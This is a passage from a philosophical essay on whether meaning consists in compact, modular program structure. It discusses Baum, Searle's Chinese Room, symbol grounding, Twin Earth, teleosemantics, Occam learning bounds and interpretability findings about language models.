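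Another of his examples is the cycle of the seasons. The learner gets four facts: spring comes after winter, summer after spring, autumn after summer and winter after autumn. A program then looks for expressions that make all four come out right. In one run, where it had to encode some other domains at the same time, it found these:

```
winter  =  K K
spring  =  K (S (K K) (K (K K)))
summer  =  K (K K)
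autumn  =  K
after   =  S (S S S) K
```

`after` applied to any x reduces to `x (K x) (S x (K x))`. When x is autumn, this becomes `K (K K) (S K (K K))`. The first `K` keeps `K K`, which is winter, and discards the rest. `after` also gives the correct next season for the other three.

K therefore means autumn in one system and false in another, while `K K` means winter in the first and true in the second. Someone who found K inside a machine could not tell what it meant without seeing what the other expressions did with it. This fits conceptual role semantics well but is awkward for anyone who hopes to find meanings by examining modules one at a time. The identity claim can still hold if the meanings belong to the whole set of modules.

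Church encoding doesn't fix reference, though. The four facts about the seasons are equally true of north, east, south and west if "after" means a quarter turn clockwise. Piantadosi acknowledges that, apart from any perceptual links, the learner knows only that spring, whatever it is, comes after winter, whatever that is. He assumes that the structures people represent are ones in the world that mattered to their evolution. Operations on the expressions then mirror relations between real things, but this doesn't determine which of two parts of the world with the same structure the expressions refer to.

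Piantadosi shares Baum's preference for short programs. He suggests giving each hypothesis a starting probability proportional to (1/2)<sup>t + l</sup>, where l is the number of S's and K's and t is the number of steps it takes to work out the known facts. Each extra symbol or step halves the probability. This handles the problem Hsu raised for Baum, that a useful description has to be fast as well as short. For his demonstrations, Piantadosi simplified this by taking the fastest encoding that fitted the facts.

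In some domains, the preferred encoding implies facts that the learner was not given. Piantadosi's program was given most of the facts about which of four animals dominates which, but none relating the first to the last. Its encoding implied that the first dominates the last and not the reverse. In another case, the program had already used facts about attraction and repulsion to sort four magnetic objects into two types, positive and negative. When it was given the fact that a new object attracts one of the negatives, it classed the object as positive, which implied how the object would behave towards all the others.

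The seasons are a weaker example, because their encoding is longer than a lookup table. The encoding above uses 18 S's and K's, which take 18 bits even without the brackets. A table with the successor of each season takes 8 bits, since each of its four entries names one season out of four. Piantadosi says that examples like this one mainly show how learners might memorise facts. He also argues that looking up a season in a database involves no semantic content. But this longer encoding handles no more cases than the database would. By Baum's standard it is therefore no more meaningful, whereas conceptual role semantics would count it as meaningful because of how its expressions act on each other.

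### Syntax as all the semantics a mind needs

In his Chinese Room argument against machine understanding, Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese following a rulebook for matching symbols. By doing so, the person gives good answers to questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Rapaport replies in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* (2002) that manipulating symbols can be enough for understanding. He calls his theory "syntactic semantics" and argues that it is a form of conceptual role semantics.

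Semantics normally relates symbols to interpretations outside the symbol system. Rapaport proposes bringing those interpretations inside the system as further symbols, so that the relation between a word and its interpretation becomes a relation between symbols, which is syntax. He also observes that people understand one thing in terms of another that they already understand. This can't go on forever, so there must be a system that one understands just by being able to work with it, which for a thinker is the language she thinks in.

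His example is Cassie, a simulated agent whose beliefs form a network of nodes. The node for her concept of roundness has links to the word "round" and to her belief that round things have curved surfaces. If Cassie hears Lewis Carroll's line "All mimsy were the borogoves", she can build nodes for "mimsy" and "borogoves", but she won't understand much because they connect to so little. Once she reads Humpty Dumpty's explanation later in the story, she has more links and understands more. A fax machine, by contrast, turns text into signals and back without linking it to anything, so it understands nothing.

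Cassie has no access to the relation between her word "round" and a round object outside her. Another agent could describe that relation, but Rapaport thinks it plays no part in explaining how she understands language. For the same reason, a chess player understands "bishop" through a link to her internal representation of a piece of wood, not to the wood itself.

Rapaport and a supporter of the identity claim would both expect to find understanding inside the program, but they would measure it differently. For Rapaport, "The larger the network, the more meaning its nodes have", so adding isolated facts about elephants to Cassie's network adds a little meaning. Baum's standard would favour a longer program only if the extra length let it handle many more cases. Baum also thinks a simulation has to correspond to reality for the modules acting on it to be grounded, while Rapaport leaves that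 question of reference to outside observers.

A large network may at least remove some ambiguity. Rapaport quotes Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who suggested that if every term in an enormous knowledge base were renamed G001, G002 and so on, one could still reconstruct the original names. A program that knew about rent and seasons as well as months would probably pass this test, so nobody would confuse its months with musical notes. But Lenat and Feigenbaum add that the person reconstructing the names would use "our knowledge of the world". The network lets someone who already knows about months recognise them, and it remains unclear whether its terms would mean anything if nobody recognised what they stood for.

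Rapaport later applied his theory to a real person in *How Helen Keller Used Syntactic Semantics to Escape from a Chinese Room* (2006). Keller, who was deaf and blind, grew up in what he regards as a sort of Chinese Room. She believed that the key to her success was learning that everything has a name. Rapaport holds that a computer could come to understand language in the same way.

The philosopher Jason Ford objected that Rapaport had changed the subject by using his own definitions of "syntax" and "semantics" without first restating Searle's argument in those terms. Searle cares about the difference between uninterpreted symbols and representations that already mean something. Ford argued that one can also draw this distinction in Rapaport's vocabulary, and that the argument from Keller then fails. In *Yes, She Was!* (2010), Rapaport replied that Ford had misunderstood him.

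Ford's distinction seems to matter in Keller's case. When she linked a word that someone spelled into her hand with the feeling of water, the feeling was presumably more than another uninterpreted symbol. If the feeling was already meaningful, the link explains how the word became meaningful. To get the same result for Cassie, Rapaport has to show either that some of Cassie's nodes are like Keller's feeling of water rather than the spelled word, or that the difference between the two is only a difference in how many links each has.

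### Goertzel's patterns

The artificial intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel regards the mind as made of patterns. He defines a pattern in something as a shorter way of producing it. By this definition, the 72-bit formula for adding modulo 113 is a pattern in the 87,000-bit table of answers. A random table of the same size would almost certainly contain no pattern that produced the whole table.

Goertzel's and Baum's accounts both centre on description length. But a pattern doesn't need to be a module, since the formula has no reusable parts, and it doesn't need to exploit anything. The tiles on a bathroom floor form a pattern because a few words can specify every tile's position, though nothing in the floor uses this fact. A theory of meaning based on patterns would need a criterion for which ones count. The identity claim provides one by requiring that the regularity be in the world and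 that the program use it.

The accounts also differ on where the short description has to be. A scientist could describe a brain's activity with a short formula that the brain doesn't contain, and the formula would still describe a pattern in that activity. For Baum, the system has to contain the compact program. This makes his claim easier to refute, since someone could examine a machine that clearly had meanings and find no such program.

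### Three kinds of understanding in language models

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. These theories can be applied to their internal organisation, which nobody designed by hand. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding and tie each to a kind of internal organisation.

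Conceptual understanding depends on features. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activity of a layer's neurons, and the model uses it to connect different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and keeping track of facts that change. Principled understanding arises when the model learns a compact circuit that connects facts it would otherwise have to memorise. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation.

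Only principled understanding closely resembles what Baum had in mind. A feature is more like a value that passes between parts of a program than like a part that others can call, so it isn't a module in the programmer's sense. Models also seem to store more features in a layer than it has neurons, by letting the directions that represent them overlap, so one neuron may help to represent hundreds of features. Storing facts doesn't require compactness, since a model can store each connection separately.

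Beckmann and Queloz also discuss an objection that applies directly to Baum. Any model that compresses its data efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data, but this correlation doesn't show that the variables are about those things in the way a person's concept of the bridge is about the bridge. Their answer draws on theories of functional role, which are closely related to conceptual role semantics. On their account, a feature represents the bridge only if it helps cause the model's behaviour concerning the bridge and the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success. When researchers forced the bridge feature far above its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge, so the feature does affect what the model writes.

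A representation should also be capable of being wrong. Beckmann and Queloz consider a theory on which training makes this possible, because it selects internal states for their effects and so gives them functions. A feature whose function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge misrepresents when it responds to a different bridge. If content requires such functions, the identity claim is false. A network with exactly the same weights that came together by accident would have the same modules but no history of selection, so nothing in it would have the function of representing anything. Beckmann and Queloz don't commit to this theory, and mention another on which it is enough that people can judge the model's uses of a concept to be right or wrong.

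They assume that understanding involves grasping connections, and conclude that what researchers have found in language models "can underwrite understanding-like unification". This does not identify understanding with internal organisation. They describe the bridge feature as giving the model a "functional analogue" of conceptual understanding. Elsewhere they go further, saying that a model's organisation can warrant attributing understanding to it "in a non-metaphorical, mechanistically grounded sense". Even this is a claim about when the attribution is justified, and a person can accept it while thinking that meaning also needs a history or a connection to the world.

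Beckmann and Queloz also ask which mechanism a language model uses in each case, rather than whether it understands in general, because the same model may use a compact circuit for one task and rely on memorised text or shallow word statistics for another. For instance, a model could have a principled understanding of addition and still repeat a proof it had memorised.

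## The view that meaning needs a link to the world or a conscious subject

Someone could accept Baum's account of how minds are organised and still deny that this organisation produces meaning. Searle denied it because he thought meaning requires a mind of the kind that brains produce. Harnad, Putnam and others think a symbol gets its meaning from a connection to the thing it stands for, or from a history that gave it a function.

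### Searle's argument

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responds to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. If a customer stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger arrived burned, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it. In the Chinese Room thought experiment, Searle imagines doing such a program's work by hand. He has three batches of Chinese writing and rules, in English, for matching characters by shape. The people outside call the batches a script (background information about restaurants), a story and questions, and they take the characters he hands back as answers. They also give him stories and questions in English. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English.

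If some program made anything that ran it understand Chinese, then Searle would understand Chinese by running it. He thinks it obvious that he wouldn't, so there is no such program. In 1984 he gave a more general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out roughly as follows:

- Programs are purely formal, which makes them syntax.
- Human minds have contents, which makes them semantic.
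- Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
- Therefore, a program alone neither amounts to a mind nor guarantees one.

This argument applies to the identity claim because modules are as formal as the rest of a program. Suppose Searle's rulebook is the calendar program with Chinese characters in place of its numbers, and he turns to the page for `wrap` whenever another page refers to it. With this compact rulebook, as with a lookup table, he would return the right month every time without knowing that he was dealing with months.

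David Chalmers answered Searle with a parody: recipes are syntax, and syntax doesn't guarantee crumbliness, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a crumbly cake. The parody is a good reminder that a running program has effects its text lacks. But a cake is crumbly partly because of the flour and butter, so Searle could reply that what a mind is made of matters too.

### Baum's answer to Searle

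Supporters of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The system would then have no part outside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word meant "hamburger".

According to Barbu, Baum responds that Searle would understand Chinese if he had internalised such a program. Barbu thinks Baum misunderstands the argument. He takes the point of the Chinese room to be that someone can pass the Turing test without understanding anything, because human understanding has intentionality and a computer's processing doesn't. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a thought can be about Manhattan. Barbu adds that Baum at one point confuses it with intention, which is what someone means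 to do.

The charge is only partly fair. Baum can follow the argument and still reject its premise that Searle could run the program without understanding. But his rejection isn't convincing as it stands, because people who understand two languages can normally say in one what they have just read in the other, and Searle couldn't do this.

David Cole and Ned Block suggested a better version, in which memorising the program would produce something more like two persons in one head. If someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?", the reply wouldn't give Searle's height, and he wouldn't be its author. Baum's theory could explain why the two don't share what they know. Searle's English-speaking modules carry out the memorised rules, much as a software interpreter runs a program, but they never use the results to answer a question in English. If so, Searle's not understanding Chinese doesn't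 show whether the memorised program has meanings.

Searle objected that the Chinese-speaking part of him would know only that one squiggle follows another, and that his critics assume it understands. He is right that they need a separate argument, but he needs one too, since the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. So neither the Chinese room nor the systems reply settles whether the identity claim is true.

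Nunes and Antunes (2024) object in *Machines of Meaning* that Searle never specifies where his rules come from. They imagine a rulebook that simulates, in every relevant detail, a person who speaks both languages. The simulated person's words could then have meanings grounded in experience, and the man in the room would be an implementation detail. This weakens Searle's argument, but if the words get their meaning from someone's past experience, the organisation of the rulebook doesn't fully explain that meaning.

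Baum's remark that executing a program is always pure syntax also weakens his case against Searle. Together with his claim that "Thought is all about semantics", it comes very close to Searle's first two premises. Since Baum also believes that the mind is a program, he has to hold that syntax alone can be sufficient for semantics. He would do better to drop the remark, which Barbu considers false on any reading. Exploiting structure in the world is not purely formal, because it is something a running machine does.

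Barbu's most serious complaint is that Baum doesn't discuss propositional attitudes or try to explain intentionality in natural terms, and that without this Baum's model can't explain anything. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing that the cup is empty or wanting it to be empty. A module for recognising cups is neither of these. An answer could draw on the modules Baum describes, which act on a simulation and set up goal conditions in it. Believing that the cup is empty could consist in simulating an empty cup, and wanting it to be empty in having an empty cup as a goal.

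That would distinguish beliefs from desires, but it wouldn't explain why the simulated cup stands for the one on the table. The model may explain how people cope with new problems, so Barbu goes too far in saying that it explains nothing. But he is right that it doesn't explain what makes a state about one thing rather than another.

### Consciousness

Searle distinguishes the original intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of written sentences, which are about something only because people interpret them. In 1980 he attributed original intentionality to the causal powers of the brain. He allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have it, but denied that any machine could have it just by running the right program. He later held that a state with original intentionality must at least be capable of becoming conscious.

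If he is right, the identity claim can be true only if the right modules guarantee consciousness. Baum thinks we are reluctant to attribute experiences to computers because we lack imagination, and predicts that we will get over it when we talk to a computer that insists it has them. This argument is weak coming from Baum, because Block's conversation machine would also insist that it has experiences if its programmers had listed such replies, and Baum doesn't think that machine understands anything.

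Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing the cells of someone's brain, a few at a time, with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. If meaning depends on the causal powers of brain cells, as Searle requires, the patient would go on talking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Nobody could detect the change, and natural selection couldn't favour creatures that mean what they say over creatures that only seem to. This doesn't prove Searle wrong, but his view makes meaning irrelevant to everything people use language for. People also readily say that toddlers and dogs understand some words, without first settling what toddlers and dogs experience.

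### Connecting symbols to things

Harnad agreed with Searle that manipulating symbols isn't enough for meaning, but he was more hopeful. He asked how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own, instead of meanings "parasitic" on those in our heads. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Harnad was asking about the symbols, not about whether the system understands them, and that he thought the problem could be solved.

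His solution relies on two kinds of non-symbolic representation, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes as iconic and categorical. Iconic representations preserve how things affect the senses, so a system can compare one input with another. Categorical representations keep only the features that mark something as a member of a kind, so the system can identify it. These representations give a basic set of names their meaning, and the system can combine those names to build other meanings. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes".

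Baum could use much of this. The part of a robot that takes in a camera image and returns "horse" is a module in the programmer's sense, and the part that handles zebras can call it. But for Harnad, the module identifies horses only because it is connected to a camera that horses affect.

Searle had already considered a robot with a camera and arms. He imagined himself inside it, receiving characters that, unknown to him, came from the camera and handing out others that moved the arms. He would still be matching shapes and would know nothing about what the robot saw. Fodor replied that this shows only that a man following rules is the wrong sort of link between a symbol and the world, so other sorts might still work.

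Fodor's reply seems right, but Searle made another point that is harder to answer. Anyone who relies on the robot has conceded that thinking is not "solely a matter of formal symbol manipulation", because the robot adds causal relations with the outside world. So even if a robot can mean things, it doesn't follow that a program alone can.

### Twin Earth for robots

Hilary Putnam's 1975 paper "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" contains the best-known argument that what is inside a thinker doesn't determine reference. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. People there call it "water", drink it and wash in it. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earthling and his double on Twin Earth could have associated the same images, habits and inferences with the word.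 Putnam argues that the Earthling was still referring to H₂O and his double to XYZ.

The human doubles can't be perfect copies, since human bodies are mostly water. Robots avoid this problem. Suppose that engineers on each planet build a robot to water plants, and that both teams happen to write exactly the same program, including this module for testing a sample s:

```
water(s):
    return clear(s) and freezes_at(s) == 0 and boils_at(s) == 100
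```

Both liquids pass the test. The programs have the same modules and the same description length, and both rely on the fact that a few tests are enough to find a liquid that plants can use. Suppose a spaceship brings the Twin Earth robot and a bucket of XYZ to Earth, and both robots test the bucket and report "water". If each robot's word refers to the liquid it has always dealt with, the Earth robot is wrong and the Twin Earth robot is right. In that case the two reports must differ in meaning, since they are about the same bucket, and so modules alone don't determine content.

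A defender of the identity claim can deny that the contents differ. Perhaps both robots mean only "clear liquid that freezes at 0 and boils at 100", in which case both reports are true. For robots this simple, that reading is at least as plausible as Putnam's. People generally use "water" for whatever substance fills their lakes and will accept correction from a chemist, but these robots do nothing comparable.

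This answer doesn't work for reports about particular things. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room". Suppose two identical robots in identical buildings both produce it, but one is in the corridor because somebody moved a sign. Each sentence is about the robot that produced it, and only one is true. The defender can say that the shared code fixes a rule that "I" refers to whichever robot is speaking. That is probably correct, but then the code determines only how reference depends on the surroundings, not what each sentence refers to.

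### Exploitation as a relation to the world

Baum's supporters have a better answer, which is that the identity claim always concerned the world as well as the code. It requires modules that exploit structure in the world, which relates them to that structure. The Earth robot's module exploits the properties of H₂O and the other robot's exploits those of XYZ, so the theory itself implies that their contents can differ.

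This answer preserves the wording of the identity claim, but an engineer who had found every module in the program would still have to look outside the program to learn what the modules meant. The answer also helps with an earlier difficulty, that the function for moving a month forward could equally well move a musical note. There is now a reason to say that the function means months when it is part of a calendar and notes when it is part of a synthesiser, but that reason is where the function is used rather than anything about the program.

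The timing of the exploitation also matters. If the Earth robot moves to Twin Earth, it starts exploiting XYZ when it first waters a plant there. If content depends on what a module currently exploits, "water" changes its reference at that point. But if content depends on what the module exploited in the past, "water" still refers to H2O, and the robot's reports of water are false for its first weeks there. Baum's formula, that meaning is the exploitation of compact structure, doesn't settle which is right.

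Mistakes are also a problem, because exploiting something is a kind of success. Suppose the robot also has a quick visual detector that responds to a polished floor as if it were a puddle. The robot drives to the floor and lowers its pump. It hasn't exploited anything, yet it seems to have represented water where there was none. A theory of content has to explain what the robot's internal state was about when the robot failed.

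### What a state is for

Teleosemantics is the view that an internal state's content depends on its function, which comes from a history of selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, and it keeps that function even when it fails. Similarly, a state in a frog's nervous system makes the frog snap at small dark moving things. If evolution kept this state because it led frogs to food, then the state represents food, and it misrepresents when the frog snaps at a thrown pellet. Supporters disagree about whether the content should be "food", "fly" or "small dark moving thing".

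Nicholas Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) develops a view of this kind that comes close to Baum's. Shea starts from what he calls task functions. A system has a task function if it robustly produces some outcome across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that outcome has the right kind of history. This history can involve natural selection, learning from feedback, a contribution to the system's own survival or deliberate design.

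An internal state then gets its content from a relation to the world that the system uses to perform its task function. The relation may be a correlation, as when a state usually occurs near water. It may also be a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among outside things. Rats, for instance, have "place cells" that fire when the rat is in particular locations. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and a rat that uses these connections to plan a route relies on their match with the layout of the maze.

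Shea's account might apply to the plant-watering robot as follows. The robot has a task function because it delivers water from many starting points and its engineers designed it to do so. The detector's "puddle" state correlates with both gleaming surfaces and water. Gleaming surfaces explain the robot's success only because they usually go with water, so the state's content is that there is water here, which is false at the polished floor. This explanation may not favour "water" over "liquid that plants can use", in which case the content doesn't distinguish between them.

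Shea and Baum both explain content by what makes a system succeed across many situations, and hold that internal states help by matching the world in ways the system exploits. Shea adds a source of functions, which determines what counts as success, and a way of choosing among the many relations that any state has to its surroundings. These let him explain error. Baum adds that the program must be compact and built from reusable parts. Shea doesn't require this, so he could credit a long, repetitive program with content if its states had the right functions and relations.

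### Whether evolution or a simulation can fill the gap

Baum can reply that he already has a source of functions. Evolution kept the modules in our heads because of what they accomplished, and in the software he proposed, a search would keep the modules that proved useful. This is a good defence of his wider theory, which is largely about evolution. It also answers Müller (2009), who argues in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* that a mind that computes over meaningless symbols could never ground them, because grounding would need intentional processes that the mind doesn't yet have. Meanings would therefore have to be there from the start. But selection can favour a useful link between a symbol and a thing without any prior grasp of either.

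The reply doesn't save the identity claim, because the same code can have different histories. A programmer who copies `month` from a calendar program into a music program, and keeps it because it transposes tunes correctly, has given it a new function without changing a character. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a more extreme case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. Fred Dretske holds that this "Swampman" has no beliefs because it lacks the right origin, just as a perfect counterfeit banknote isn't money. He thought the same of most machines, but his account seems to allow content in an artificial system that gets its states by learning.

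Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts, and a defender of the identity claim can say that his modules give him thoughts at once. Shea's view is less extreme than Dretske's, because it allows a newly formed creature to acquire functions as it learns and as its behaviour keeps it alive. But a defender who relies on Swampman can't also use functions supplied by evolution to explain what the modules are about, since content would then depend on history and the modules alone wouldn't be enough.

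Baum can also draw on the domain simulation, the inner model on which modules act. SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd developed at MIT from 1968, had a similar model. It obeyed English commands to move blocks, cones and balls around in a virtual world. Its programmers made words such as "red" and "block" correspond to features of that world rather than to physical objects.

Putnam later described a human version, a brain in a vat whose nerves connect to a computer that generates a virtual world. He argued that the brain's word "vat" wouldn't refer to vats, because the brain had never had contact with one. A system that has only acted on its own simulation is in much the same position.

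Baum requires the simulation to be faithful to reality, but a simulation can be faithful to something only if it is already about it. On Shea's account, the system must use the match between model and world to get things done in the world, which takes sensors and some means of acting. Having sensors doesn't settle where the content comes from. Nunes and Antunes point out that Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s, perceived rooms, made plans and carried them out, but that its programmers had specified by hand what its symbols stood for. Shea would count deliberate design as a legitimate source of function, whereas Nunes and Antunes want the machine to learn the connections itself, but on both views the simulation alone is not enough for meaning.

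### Language models

Language models have revived the dispute because they learn from text how words relate to other words. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) points out that similar patterns of use can reveal that two words have similar meanings, but not what those meanings are. Kennington holds that text is as ungrounded as any other string of symbols, and that words get grounded in what people see, hear and otherwise sense. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly holds that a system doesn't represent the meanings of its symbols, however sensible its output looks, if its representations have statistical links to one another but none to physical or experiential referents.

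Not everyone accepts that meaning needs a link to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, for instance, suggests that meanings may be grounded in other symbols. This is close to Rapaport's view and, like his, does not explain reference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a more direct challenge, because they accept that grounding requires a link to the world and argue that some language models have one. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including links to the senses and agreement between speakers, and argue that the central one is reference. On their view, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They think the best candidates are models tuned with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. They claim only that such models' internal states can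 be about the world, not that the models understand anything.

Under Shea's framework, tuning might matter because it changes what a model is rewarded for. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for matching text, whether or not the text is true. If people then reward correct answers, training favours internal states that help the model get facts about the world right. But raters reward what they believe or like to hear, so some states may acquire the function of pleasing people instead of tracking facts. Pictures might not be enough either, since a model that learns to match images with captions may be rewarded only for matching them.

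If this account is right, tuning could give a module content without changing the module. Suppose part of a network already gives countries' capitals accurately, and tuning leaves its weights alone because the answers it contributes to are rated highly. Its structure is the same, but it now has a history of being kept for getting capitals right. Anyone who identifies meaning with modular structure has to say that the module was about capitals all along, or accept that its content depends on more than the program.

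## Whether a compact program thereby understands

Baum could concede that a module's reference comes partly from outside the program and still hold that compactness separates a program that understands from a lookup table that gives the same answers. His main reason for valuing compactness is a theorem about learning. But the theorem concerns success on new cases, and it takes further argument to show that such success amounts to understanding.

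### Why short programs generalise

Blumer and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's Razor*, showed that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations can be used to learn quickly. They used the definition of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, under which a learner who has seen a moderate number of random examples will probably have a hypothesis that is right about nearly all new ones.

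The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose a learner chooses from a list of 2<sup>n</sup> programs, such as all those that n bits can encode. She sees m examples, drawn independently from some source, and picks a program that gets all of them right. Let e be the error rate she will tolerate on new cases, and d the risk she will accept of picking a program whose error rate is higher than e.

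Call a program bad if its error rate is above e. A bad program gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − e, so it gets all m right with probability less than (1 − e)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most exp(−em). The list contains at most 2<sup>n</sup> bad programs, so the chance that even one of them passes is at most 2<sup>n</sup> × exp(−em). This is no more than d as long as

```
m ≥ (n ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / e
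```

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For addition modulo 113, let e be 0.05 and d be 0.01. The nine-character formula has 72 bits, so about 1,090 examples are enough. A bad formula would pass that many tests with a probability of at most about 5 in 10<sup>25</sup>, and there are only about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> formulas of this length. For the 87,000-bit lookup table, the same calculation gives about 1.2 million examples, which is more than ninety times the 12,769 cases that exist.

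The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, not the minimum. A learner who writes down every answer she is shown will have seen 95% of the pairs after about 38,000 random draws, far fewer than 1.2 million. But after 1,090 draws she will have seen only about 8% of them, while the learner with the formula will almost certainly have finished.

The program doesn't have to be the shortest one that fits the examples. In their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani require only that the length of the hypothesis grow more slowly than the number of examples. The closer the two growth rates are, the more examples are needed to guarantee accurate prediction, and that number tends to infinity as the rates become equal. They wouldn't expect a hypothesis to have any predictive power if it just stored the examples in a table and gave an arbitrary answer for everything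 else. This is the mathematical version of Baum's contrast between compact programs and tables.

### What the theorem leaves out

Shortness comes into the proof only because there are few short programs. Cosma Shalizi makes this point in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) with a deliberately silly example. He numbers all possible rules and has the learner consider only those whose number is p to the power p<sup>p</sup>, where p is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, there are 168 such rules. The third has a number more than 2,000 digits long, so nearly all of them are enormous programs. Yet if one of them gets all 1,000 examples right, the learner can be even more confident in it than in a nine-character formula, because she chose from only 168 candidates.

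These rules are short in a language that names only those 168, since 8 bits can then pick one out, but this makes shortness depend on the choice of language. It also doesn't help Baum. Suppose a learner knows that the answers come from one of two complete lookup tables, one for addition modulo 113 and one for multiplication. By the formula above, 106 examples are enough for her to choose between them. The theorem covers the table she chooses just as well as it covers the formula, even though the table exploits no structure by Baum's standard. If anyone exploited structure here, it was whoever narrowed the choice to two tables.

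The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that a learner could equally well use an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that this algorithm isn't well defined, since a hypothesis may have no longest description. But they agree with him that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They see the advantage of shortness as practical. A learner who knows nothing about the right answer can start with the shortest programs and work upwards until one fits, whereas a learner who restricts herself to some other small set of programs needs a reason to think the right answer is in it.

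The theorem doesn't measure modularity either. The two versions of the calendar program, with and without `wrap`, give the same answers, so they have the same error rate on new cases. Yet the theorem requires about 14,800 examples for the version with `wrap` and 18,200 for the other, only because the other is 30 characters longer. A program with no modules would get the same guarantee as a modular program of the same length.

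Finally, the new cases have to come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose all the examples of addition modulo 113 are pairs whose sum is below 113. The program `a+b` gets them all right, and since it is 24 bits long, about 425 examples are enough to guarantee that it will do well on more pairs like these. But on the full range of pairs, it is wrong about half the time. This matters for Baum because he wants compactness to explain how people cope with situations, such as playing chess, that are unlike those in which their minds evolved.

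Baum moves from classifying examples to acting, and from success on new examples to meaning. He calls this an extrapolation and a conjecture. Someone might extend the theorem to actions, but no theorem of this sort could show that success amounts to meaning, because its conclusion is always an error rate.

Baum's numbers illustrate the difficulty with actions. If the genome's 80 million bits were a program that fitted labelled examples, the formula would require about 1.1 billion examples at the same e and d. He estimates that evolution had about 10<sup>35</sup> trials. However, a creature's survival is not a correct answer to a labelled example, and the trials are not independent, because creatures inherit both their genes and their surroundings from their parents. The comparison makes it plausible that compact genomes cope well with new conditions, but doesn't prove it.

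### The WinZip objection

Baum writes that compressing a large amount of data into a short enough description yields "real meaning about the world". Laakso challenges this with the example of WinZip, which nobody thinks has found any meaning even in the files it compresses. He expects Baum to answer that WinZip doesn't compress a wide enough range of information into a small enough space. He then asks why a "SuperWinZip" that compressed more things better would achieve understanding, and he finds no answer in Baum's book.

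There is something to the answer that Laakso anticipates. Zip programs rely on the Lempel–Ziv method, which replaces a run of symbols that has occurred before with a pointer to the earlier occurrence. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, notes that this works when a sequence keeps the same statistics throughout, but fails on even simple sequences that don't. People can work out such sequences, including this one, which is similar to an example of his:

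```
1,6,1,6, 2,7,2,7,2, 3,8,3,8,3,8, 1,7,1,7, 2,8,2,8,2, ...
```

Each block alternates between two numbers and is one number longer than the block before it. The starting number goes up by one each time until the pattern begins again with a wider gap between the two numbers. A short program can generate the whole sequence, but WinZip looks for exact repeats, so it misses most of the regularities that such a program would use. This shows that WinZip isn't SuperWinZip, but it doesn't settle whether a compact program understands.

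A better reply is that a zip file records structure without using it. Suppose someone writes out the addition table row by row, with one byte for each answer, and zips it. Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, so the zip program can replace nearly all of each row with a pointer, and the file shrinks from 12,769 bytes to a few hundred. The zip file therefore reflects a real regularity in addition, but it doesn't use that regularity to add. Anyone who wants to know 100 + 20 has to unpack the table and look up the answer, and if the last row was missing when the file was made, unpacking won't restore it.

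This reply emphasizes use, and a compressor can be used to make predictions. To predict the next entry in a sequence, one can add each possible entry in turn, compress the result and see which file is shortest. A zip program given the first hundred rows could in principle predict most of the next row this way, because continuing a repeated run adds almost nothing to the compressed file's length. If a robot used a SuperWinZip to make such predictions and chose its actions by them, it would be exploiting structure in the world. Baum should then say that the robot's program has meanings, which isn't absurd in this case.

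So the objection refutes the simpler claim that meaning comes from compression, but not the identity claim, which was always about exploiting structure. Franz wants to build general intelligence from a general compressor, but also proposes adding a system for grounded reasoning to it.

### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld also thinks that understanding involves compression, but in *Understanding as Compression* (2019) he defines understanding something as compressing information about it in a way that makes the information mentally useful. According to the paper's abstract, this requires a "representational kernel" and the ability to generate from it whatever information one needs about the subject.

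Both parts of the definition matter. Someone who has memorised the text `(a+b)%113` without knowing what % does has a kernel but can't use it. The same is true of someone who has a zipped addition table but has lost the program to unzip it. Block's conversation machine produces everything required but has no kernel, only the full list of conversations.

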